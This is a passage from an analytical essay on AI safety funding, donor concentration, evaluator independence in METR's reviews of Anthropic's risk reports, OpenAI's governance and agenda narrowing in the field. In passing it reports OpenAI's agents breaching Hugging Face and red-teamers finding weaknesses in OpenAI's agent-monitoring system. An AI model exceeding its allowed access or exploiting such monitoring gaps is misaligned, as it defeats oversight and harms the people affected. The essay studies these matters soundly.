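### MIRI's income as a test

Jenkins and Eckert found that a few funders knowingly supported militant groups, so accounts of movement funding that imply large donors support only moderates overstate the historical evidence. MIRI is a useful test of whether large donors to AI safety support only moderates, because it calls for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, which few governments want, and has described its fundraising in unusual detail.

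MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. It could wait that long partly because it received two large gifts in 2021. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave about $15.6 million, with a limit on how much of it MIRI could spend each year through 2024, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million. MIRI was also spending less than when its research team was largest. But the 2021 donors had given to a research institute, and by 2025 MIRI was mainly a campaigning organization that did not know who would fund its new work.

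The December 2025 appeal raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The $3.4 million total was 57% of the $6 million goal, but still the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. Of the donors' $1.8 million, 62% came from 155 people who had given before and the rest from 195 new donors. Many former supporters therefore accepted the turn to advocacy, though the figures leave out those who had stopped giving. MIRI also pointed to a fall in cryptocurrency prices that autumn, which may have kept some of its usual donors away.

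The rest came from two people. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the goal, and shortly afterward Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI had expected to spend much of the year looking for money, but its reserves roughly tripled.

In this case, large donors did not fund only moderates. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies a halt would stop, and so was Tallinn, who had supplied the matching funds. MIRI had changed its strategy about three years before it received the $10 million, which counts against the idea that money drew it into advocacy.

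A weaker version of the claim still holds. Moskovitz's gift is one-sixteenth of what Coefficient committed to Resolution, and MIRI thanks him personally without mentioning Coefficient. A donor can support a controversial group without asking professional grantmakers to defend it, but such support depends on one person's judgment, and other groups can't easily count on it. If Coefficient itself began funding groups that want a halt, that would be much stronger evidence that the field's regular funding was open to them.

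MIRI also uses conventional methods to pursue its radical aims. It publishes books, drafts treaties and briefs legislators, all of which foundations have paid for since the 1960s. Jenkins and Eckert were interested in militancy, which includes how a group applies pressure as well as what it wants. The gift therefore shows that a very rich donor will pay for a drastic demand pursued by conventional means. A $10 million gift to people who block the entrance of a data center would be a harder test of Jenkins and Eckert's argument.

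The gifts made MIRI more dependent in the sense that its funding is more concentrated. The December fundraiser scored about 0.22 for funder concentration, because SFF supplied nearly half the money and no other donor seems to have given a large part. Including the two later gifts raises the score to about 0.42, and Moskovitz alone accounts for 61% of the total. But MIRI already has the money and can live on it for years, so Moskovitz has less power over it than if he had promised the same $10 million in annual installments. He may gain influence later, once MIRI has hired people it can keep only if he gives again.

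### Attempts to find more donors

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, agrees that the field relies on too few donors. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it argued that a wider range of donors would make the field more resilient and let researchers explore more directions. The argument is sensible, and it also serves Coefficient's own interests, because Coefficient can hardly leave an area while its grantees have no other funders.

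SFF has tried to solve the problem with matching pledges, in which it promises to match other donations to a group at a fixed rate, up to a set sum. In 2025 these pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended. GovAI was due to receive $696,000 of its $756,000 this way, and METR $428,000 of its $548,000. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a better score because the software counted the outside money as part of the benefit.

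MIRI's donors gave $582,427 on December 31, the last day to earn the match. That suggests the deadline prompted some people to give, but they might have given the same amount later without it. A match also doesn't necessarily make a group independent. If its supporters give mainly because Tallinn will double the money, the group could lose both their donations and his if he stops.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million from several funders, which it planned to spend on a technical governance team, fellowships for more than 20 people a year and a third annual workshop, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. It is hard to judge FAR.AI's independence from the number of funders without knowing how much each gave. Four funders who each gave $7.5 million would produce a concentration score of 0.25. If one gave $27 million and three gave $1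 million each, the score would be 0.81, close to the score of 1 for a single donor. SFF's 2025 recommendation for FAR.AI was $919,000, including $719,000 in matching pledges, which would be only about 3% of $30 million. Donors of that size add to the number of funders but could not keep the organization open on their own.

Smaller groups still have to plan from year to year. Forethought, which studies how to handle a transition to superintelligent AI, had enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It was trying to raise another $3.9 million, and Resolution's grant was about 41 times that amount. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* said that without more money, the group might hire fewer researchers than it thought best, even though it had strong candidates.

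### Money from AI company shares

The biggest change in funding may come from the AI companies' own success. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic completed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Pollard reports that the offering valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock.

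Two months earlier, Berger had told Smith that wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The number comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for charity, and assumed they would give away 10% of it each year, or $37 billion. Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, but noted that it was less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

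Both parts of the calculation could be wrong. The projection assumed both companies would list their shares, and neither had when Berger spoke. It also depends on donors giving much faster than the law requires of private foundations, which must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, the same $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year. Ransohoff thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' value doubled and donors gave faster. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

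The money will also arrive slowly, and much of it will go to other causes. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. About half of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026 was for global health charities. Grants also need people to assess them, and Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its work. New donors who rely on its advice may therefore increase the influence of the same grantmakers. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the scarce resource would then be recommendations rather than money.

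A fall in AI share prices could undo much of this. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft reported getting an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but personally would have guessed higher. Applied to Ransohoff's model, such a fall would cut annual giving from $37 billion to $7.4 billion. Austin Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, groups with several donors could lose most of them at once.

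People disagree about how much harm this would do. TNW argues that money for independent checks on AI would run out just as the case for them became stronger. One of Chen's commenters thought it might not matter much, because a crash would probably mean AI was advancing more slowly and extra safety funding was worth less. That may be true of research on future systems, but companies would still be running their existing models, perhaps with fewer safety staff, and somebody would still have to test them. Groups that do this testing have the best reason to ask for several years of funding now, while their donors are rich.

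Donors who own AI shares also have a possible conflict of interest. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump have accused the safety community of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the amount they can give to charity may still depend on Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI is the best evidence that owning such shares does not always decide what a donor supports, because MIRI's campaign to halt AI development would presumably make the shares worth much less if it succeeded. But this is only one gift, from a donor with another fortune. Most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have no other fortune, and many have yet to make a large donation.

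## Dependence on the AI companies under study

An institute that takes no money from AI companies may still need them for its research. Only a company can give access to its unreleased models, its training records and its logs of what AI agents do on its computers, so an institute can't replace lost access the way it can replace a lost grant. A critic who needs this access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

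### Co-optation at the Tennessee Valley Authority

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the classic study of how organizations absorb possible opponents. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency founded in 1933, built dams, sold cheap electricity and ran farm programs in a poor region of the American South. Private power companies opposed it, and local leaders had reason to distrust an agency from Washington. The TVA responded by working through local organizations, an approach it described as grass-roots democracy.

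Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new elements into an organization's leadership or policymaking "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence." In formal co-optation, the organization gives people visible positions but keeps the power to decide. The Tennessee Valley Authority set up local farmers' associations to help with its fertilizer trials, and Selznick thought such associations shared in the administrative work far more than in the decisions.

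In informal co-optation, an organization gives an outside group real influence over policy in return for its support, usually without announcing it. The TVA left much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges, which were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby for mostly better-off farmers. These allies defended the TVA politically. In return, it sided with them against other federal farm agencies and gave up much of the public land it had planned to keep around its reservoirs, so the bargain changed the TVA as well as its allies. *Power Plays*, a later history of the agency, puts more weight on open conflict and "ruthless domination," so some of what Selznick saw as bargaining may have been one side defeating another.

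An evaluator can cooperate with a company without being co-opted. If a company gives an evaluator access to a model and the evaluator publishes a list of the model's faults, both benefit and both remain free to object. Cooperation becomes co-optation if an evaluator that could have caused the company trouble criticizes it less because of the relationship. That is hard to establish, because someone who has seen a company's safeguards may have good reason to worry less. It would help to compare the evaluator's conclusions with those of researchers who saw the same evidence and wanted nothing further from the company.

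### What an evaluator needs from a company

A campaigner can work from newspapers, published papers and leaks, and doesn't need a company's permission to protest outside its offices. But to test a model before its release, an evaluator such as METR has to ask the developer for access. The developer decides when to grant it and whether to include the model's written reasoning. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

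The company also chooses which internal records to show. An evaluator often cannot tell what is missing and has to assume that employees are answering honestly. After several weeks of working with helpful employees, the evaluator may start to see the company's problems as they do.

Evaluators and AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers. Barnes, METR's founder, has said that METR needs people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies and has to compete with those companies for them. Researchers can also leave evaluators for AI companies, and someone who may later want a job at a company has a personal reason not to embarrass it.

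AI companies give METR a lot of free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for their models. If a company stopped supplying them, METR could pay to use a public model, though it might have to run fewer tests. Free tokens are therefore much easier to replace than access to an unreleased model.

Finally, a company will usually share secrets only with people who agree not to publish them without its consent. A researcher might then leave out a borderline passage to avoid a week of negotiation. Such omissions are as hard to document when researchers expect a company to object as when they expect a donor to.

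A company can also influence criticism through its choice of evaluators. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that after OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside groups, including Redwood Research. There is no sign that OpenAI chose Redwood because it would be lenient. But over several years, a company could favor evaluators it liked without asking any of them to change their reports.

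### METR's rules on payment and publication

METR has the strictest funding rules. It refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, so no AI company could shut it down by withdrawing a grant. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies. Its donors include foundations, pooled funds, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from its contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

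METR's rules on publication involve more compromise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence about whether their AI agents might cause harm. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control. It also said that, except where the report noted otherwise, nobody had removed information important to its conclusions. Such a statement is a valuable safeguard because it at least lets readers know when important evidence is missing.

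METR also has to convince companies that it can keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can then challenge a conclusion before METR publishes it.

### Anthropic's risk reports as a test

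METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of whether access has softened METR's criticism. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to an early report on sabotage by its models were justified on balance. In May 2026, METR (2026) was much more critical of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

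Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the report. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

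Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the misalignment risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. They had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers of the public version cannot check them.

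Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic had provided the team's six members with hardware and a place to work. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. People who work in a company's offices on its equipment can meet the financial part of that standard more easily than the operational part.

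On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its companion was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The terms differed from those of the October review.

| | October 20 review | November 5 assessment and review |
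|---|---|---|
| Evidence METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative about research acceleration |
| METR's conclusion | Risk from misalignment was low, but the report could not confidently rule misalignment out | Risk from automated research was low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

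Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it had more power over that one. It removed far more in November. METR had seen more confidential information by then, which helps explain the difference. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, but the redactions would also have been convenient if some of the evidence was embarrassing. More access can leave an evaluator better informed without giving the public much more to check.

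However, METR's access allowed it to tell the public how a report by Anthropic could have been more informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

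In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that expert judgment is enough. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make standardized claims that an outsider could verify. Unlike an auditor, who can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, an evaluator of AI risk often has to decide what would count as an adequate answer.

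These reviews are good evidence that METR does not simply obey Anthropic, since it published harsh criticism while Anthropic could still have vetoed it. They are weaker evidence against subtler forms of co-optation, because a company can tolerate an evaluator that faults its evidence but accepts its conclusion. A harder test would be whether METR, if it found a model too dangerous to use, would say so while hoping the company would grant it access again.

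### Two opposite accusations

Some critics think METR was never independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges writes a newsletter about AI and benefits from the attention a fierce attack attracts, but many of the facts the article cites are easy to check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research center with some of them. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

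Gyges also argues that free tokens are worth millions of dollars, and describes an indirect link between METR's funding and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and that program gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR all along but admits that this can't be proved.

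The strongest objection in the article is that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't expel its government supervisor. METR refuses payment, a stricter policy than that of ordinary accounting firms, which take fees from the companies they audit. But the law requires those audits, so a company that dismisses its auditor usually has to hire another.

The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against internet censorship and asks readers for donations, has the opposite worry. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), it calls the evaluators "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and compares them to the disinformation specialists it has long opposed. It argues that safety groups publicize alarming incidents and that the resulting fear helps them gain power over AI. The foundation has an interest in finding a new opponent that resembles its old one. METR also has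 an interest, because a law requiring embedded evaluators would increase demand for its work.

METR should be too easy on Anthropic if Gyges is right, and should exaggerate the danger if the foundation is right. METR found that the risk was low, which counts against exaggeration, but it also described the evidence as inadequate, which counts against leniency. A determined critic could still combine the two accusations, since an evaluator can make itself look useful to everybody by calling AI dangerous and the companies that host it cooperative.

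Silva (2026) argues in *Whose Safety?* that AI developers, government institutes and research nonprofits together decide which risks count as safety problems, and that they mostly leave out racism and other discrimination. This objection would hold even if every METR finding were correct. Silva did the work on a fellowship from Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and co-author Serena Oduro works at the Data & Society Research Institute. Both organizations have a stake in how broadly people define safety.

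### OpenAI as a hard case

OpenAI is the best-known example of a mission-driven organization that came to depend on investors. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, so it is not evidence that advocacy groups turn into research institutes. It is, however, a test of how much the need for money and computing power can change an organization, even one whose mission has unusually strong legal protection.

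In its founding announcement, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. They created a company that could take investment, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and left the nonprofit in control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and supplied the computing.

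OpenAI's nonprofit board used its control of the company in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The directors had complete authority on paper, but in practice they had little more than the TVA's farmers' associations, perhaps partly because they barely explained their decision. Staff might have reacted differently if they had understood it, although many also owned a stake in the company and stood to lose money if it collapsed.

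In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general did not depend on OpenAI, which may be why they could do more to preserve the nonprofit's control than its own directors had in 2023.

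It is harder to judge whether this was goal displacement. OpenAI's leaders had correctly learned that leading AI research would become extremely expensive. But they could have studied other companies' models instead, which would have been cheaper but would have meant giving up their chance to build the most advanced systems themselves. OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Setting a condition like this in advance makes a later change easier to judge. However, OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects qualified, and in late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic.

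### Should safety researchers leave?

METR's problem is more personal for employees who work on safety, because the company they might criticize pays their salaries. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken," Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

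In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, Yoshua Bengio urged more employees to leave. He runs LawZero, a research nonprofit that could hire some of them, so he has an interest in the matter but can also offer an alternative.

The main argument for staying is that the companies will keep building AI anyway, and people inside can find problems before a model is released. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. For someone who thinks that resigning would change nothing, a high risk from the industry is a reason to stay in it and try to reduce that risk.

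Some employees who stayed at AI companies have still spoken out. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development. Cotra noted that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Outsiders with temporary access may have had an effect too. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found new weaknesses. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI explained that month in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

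It is hard to tell how much credit insiders deserve for any of this. The companies had suffered a series of public incidents that might have forced changes regardless of who worked there. A company also benefits from employing respected safety researchers even if it ignores them, because they reassure customers, regulators and recruits.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave, but that those who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organization then hears fewer complaints. When one member of a safety team resigns, the public may gain a well-informed witness, but the company may end up with a more compliant replacement. If half the team left together, the company would find them much harder to replace.

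Whether it is better to stay or leave probably also depends on the job. Someone who can delay a release loses that influence by leaving, even if keeping it requires public silence. A person gives up much less by leaving a job where nobody has to act on their reports, which is closer to formal co-optation. Outsiders can rarely tell from a job title which position someone holds, so they depend on people like Robinson to describe what happened to their work.

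## Agenda narrowing and how to measure it

Agenda narrowing is a lasting reduction in the range of problems and remedies that an organization or field will work on. The definition includes remedies because a field could study every danger of AI and still never discuss a ban. A safety researcher's departure from an AI company can contribute to narrowing if nobody else takes up the question they were working on.

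Within a single organization, narrowing can look like specialization. Suppose five institutes each divide their time equally among the same five problems, from discrimination to loss of control. If each institute picks a different problem and drops the other four, every institute has narrowed, but the field still covers all five problems, probably better than before. If they all pick the same problem, the field has narrowed too. The formula for funder concentration can measure this difference if it uses shares of research effort instead of shares of income. Each institute's score rises from 0.20 to 1 in both cases, but the field's score stays at 0.20 if they pick different problems and rises to 1 if they pick the same one. MIRI specialized when it left rationality training to CFAR, because the field still covered that work.

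Measuring narrowing requires data on the whole field from at least two dates, sorted into the same categories. The choice of categories can determine the result. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They argue that this definition conflicts with how many people in the field talk, partly because safety researchers tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophe. Neglect of biased hiring software would count as a gap in the field's agenda under the simple definition, but the problem would be outside the field's scope under a definition limited to catastrophe.

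### How an agenda can narrow without a decision

Researchers need problems they can publish on. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes how two fields turned social dangers into technical problems. AI safety researchers began with the fear of extinction and came to focus on value alignment, the question of whether a machine's programmed objective matches what people want, which they could study with tools from game theory. Researchers on fair machine learning began with inequality and came to focus on criteria they could calculate, such as equal error rates for different groups. These changes made progress possible, but they also made it easy to neglect questions that didn't fit the mathematics, such as whether anybody should build the system at all.

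Reviewers can have the same effect. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited a 2024 journal issue on AI and power, made up largely of papers that had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that many earlier reviewers had in effect told the authors not to name power. Journals reject papers for many reasons, and editors who collect rejected papers are likely to think those reasons were bad. But Metcalf had some evidence for his claim, because he and Burrell had asked the authors for the earlier reviews.

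Cost also affects what researchers study. In the survey of 93 researchers by Bo and colleagues, those with technical backgrounds tended to value research on human subjects less and to collaborate less with other disciplines. The main obstacles to such research were practical, including a lack of time, money and participants. Many respondents also described tensions with their mentors or institutions. A doctoral student who wants to know whether a chatbot harms its users may write a benchmark instead, because it is cheaper than a user study and more familiar to the supervisor.

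Funders select topics, as Good Ventures did when it withdrew from several small subjects, but grants don't fully explain which topics get attention. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while funding for governance outpaced publications. The interpretability gap probably exists because AI companies do much of this research and pay for it themselves, so it never appears in grant records. Companies may therefore influence the agenda in ways that a study of foundations would miss.

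Training passes on a way of working. *Building the field of AI safety* puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, and attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training. Newcomers in a mentoring program such as MATS typically spend several months on a question from an established researcher's agenda. MATS has many more applicants than places, so mentors can choose people who already like their approach. Some of those people later become mentors, and an unfashionable idea that nobody teaches can disappear even if nobody has rejected it.

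Finally, people may keep quiet about remedies they expect others to dislike. In December 2022 the AI researcher Katja Grace wrote that people worried about catastrophic AI had given surprisingly little thought to slowing its development. Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy complained that some groups concerned with catastrophe try hard to look like ordinary think tanks, and that some want to avoid attacks from politicians. Such silence leaves little record, and only interviews or private documents could show the reason for it.

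### The study of AI safety's culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), is the fullest account of how these habits spread. They studied how members of the AI safety field sustain it as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

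They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds forums about the future of humanity. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings on those forums, reading papers about how to make the models safer. At each step, the same community supplies the problem, the reading and the colleagues. By then the community's members also work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so their ideas reach people who have never visited the forums.

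Money can bring in people who don't share a community's ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors treated FTX Future Fund grants as ordinary research money and used them to get out of teaching for a semester. In 2022, Ahmed had wondered whether the whole community might dissolve within a year. In 2024, after losing one of its richest donors, it was larger than ever, which suggests that shared habits held it together at least as much as FTX's money did.

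This is good evidence of how a style of research gets passed on, but much weaker evidence of narrowing. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare the range of topics at two dates, and they deliberately left out most of the work of parallel communities such as AI ethics. Researchers with shared habits can also reach different conclusions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with experts, found more disagreement than expected about what would go wrong and what might prevent it. The interviewer had asked people to avoid deferring to others, which probably brought out differences they would not have mentioned in a grant application.

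### Who writes papers with whom

Coauthorship shows more exactly how far safety and ethics researchers keep apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classified a paper as safety or ethics if it matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed if it matched both sets, as 9.5% did. They classified authors the same way and linked coauthors, excluding anyone with only one paper.

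In the study's network of 4,564 authors, 83.1% of collaborations joined authors of the same category. Others are most likely to quote this figure, but 51% of the authors were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated camps. The overall rate is also higher than the rates for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%), so it cannot be an average of the two and presumably depends on how the calculation treats mixed authors.

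Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels at random, to see how divided the same network would look by chance.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors who can reach each other through at most five links | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the two groups that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same share after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0% | 0% |

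Safety and ethics authors are harder to connect than chance would predict, but only modestly. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them. But most of that fragility also appears when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so it seems to come from a few prolific authors holding the whole network together.

The study covers only conference papers, so it leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. It also treats six years as one period. Two communities that rarely write together could still cover a broad agenda between them, as the specialized institutes did. The agenda suffers if problems that need both kinds of expertise go unstudied, or if officials listen to only one side. Roytburg and Miller give two examples of one-sided advice: the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*,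 which they think largely neglected bias and fairness, and UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which don't address long-term catastrophe.

### What the papers are about

Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers.

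By comparison, the three largest ethics topics made up 60% of ethics papers. The concentration formula gives about 0.20 for the 19 safety topics on Silva's list and 0.14 for the 20 ethics topics, so safety looks narrower. The list also sorts each field's topics into seven broad groups. Using those groups, safety scores 0.24 and ethics 0.27, so ethics looks slightly narrower, even though the papers are the same. Anyone who reports that a field has a narrow agenda should therefore show that the result holds with a different set of categories.

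These totals are also of little use for measuring change over time, but Silva reports that safety papers shifted from understanding models toward attacking and constraining language models. The shift may be narrowing, or researchers may just have followed the technology, since language models became far more important during those years.

### Counting researchers and advocates

In 2025 Green-Lowe tried to measure which remedies people promote in Washington, which conference papers can't show, by counting jobs. He used the websites of organizations working on AI governance in the United States, supplemented by LinkedIn. He classed a "researcher," "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff by the work they supported. He left out technical alignment researchers, government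 employees, most professors, and people who worked on recruiting or fundraising.

The result was 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He then assumed that researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as professionals, which reduced the ratio to nearly three to one. He also excluded the ten people at his own organization because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would have made the original ratio 3.1 to one.

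Green-Lowe thought the ratio should be reversed, and compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is valuable to a crew of a thousand but mostly a waste for a crew of two, who need another carpenter. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* cites his reason for concentrating on Congress, which he considered the only institution both strong enough to overrule the largest companies and stable enough for its decisions to last.

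The count is useful but hard to check because Green-Lowe did not publish the list of people. He said publishing it would distract from his argument and upset groups that value discretion, though he offered to show it to some critics privately. He was also raising money for advocacy at the time. Somebody else could repeat the count from public websites, and an error of ten or twenty jobs would not reverse the result.

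It is less clear that the ratio is wrong. One good study can help advocates in many countries for years, while a meeting with a legislator affects one bill. *Position* (2024), a paper calling for more technical research on governance, warns that badly designed rules could fail to make AI safer while giving large companies an advantage over small ones. The comparison with surveyors works only if advocates already know which rules to seek.

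A count taken at one point in time can't show that the agenda narrowed. Few AI safety organizations began as campaign groups, so researchers probably outnumbered advocates from the start. The field may always have considered a narrow range of remedies, which is a different problem from abandoning a wider range.

### Two opposite complaints

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think AI safety has drawn attention away from people whom AI already harms. They trace the field to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and connect its ideas about intelligence to early eugenics. Critics who share their concern argue that money, talent and attention are limited, and that a remote chance of extinction can outweigh any amount of discrimination in a calculation that counts all future lives. Silva quotes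 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everybody is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter."

Torres knows the movement from the inside, as Michels knew the SPD, having spent ten years in it and worked on AI safety. But concern about AI safety has more than one origin. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, long before effective altruism existed, that machines might dominate people. An idea's origins also don't show whether it is true.

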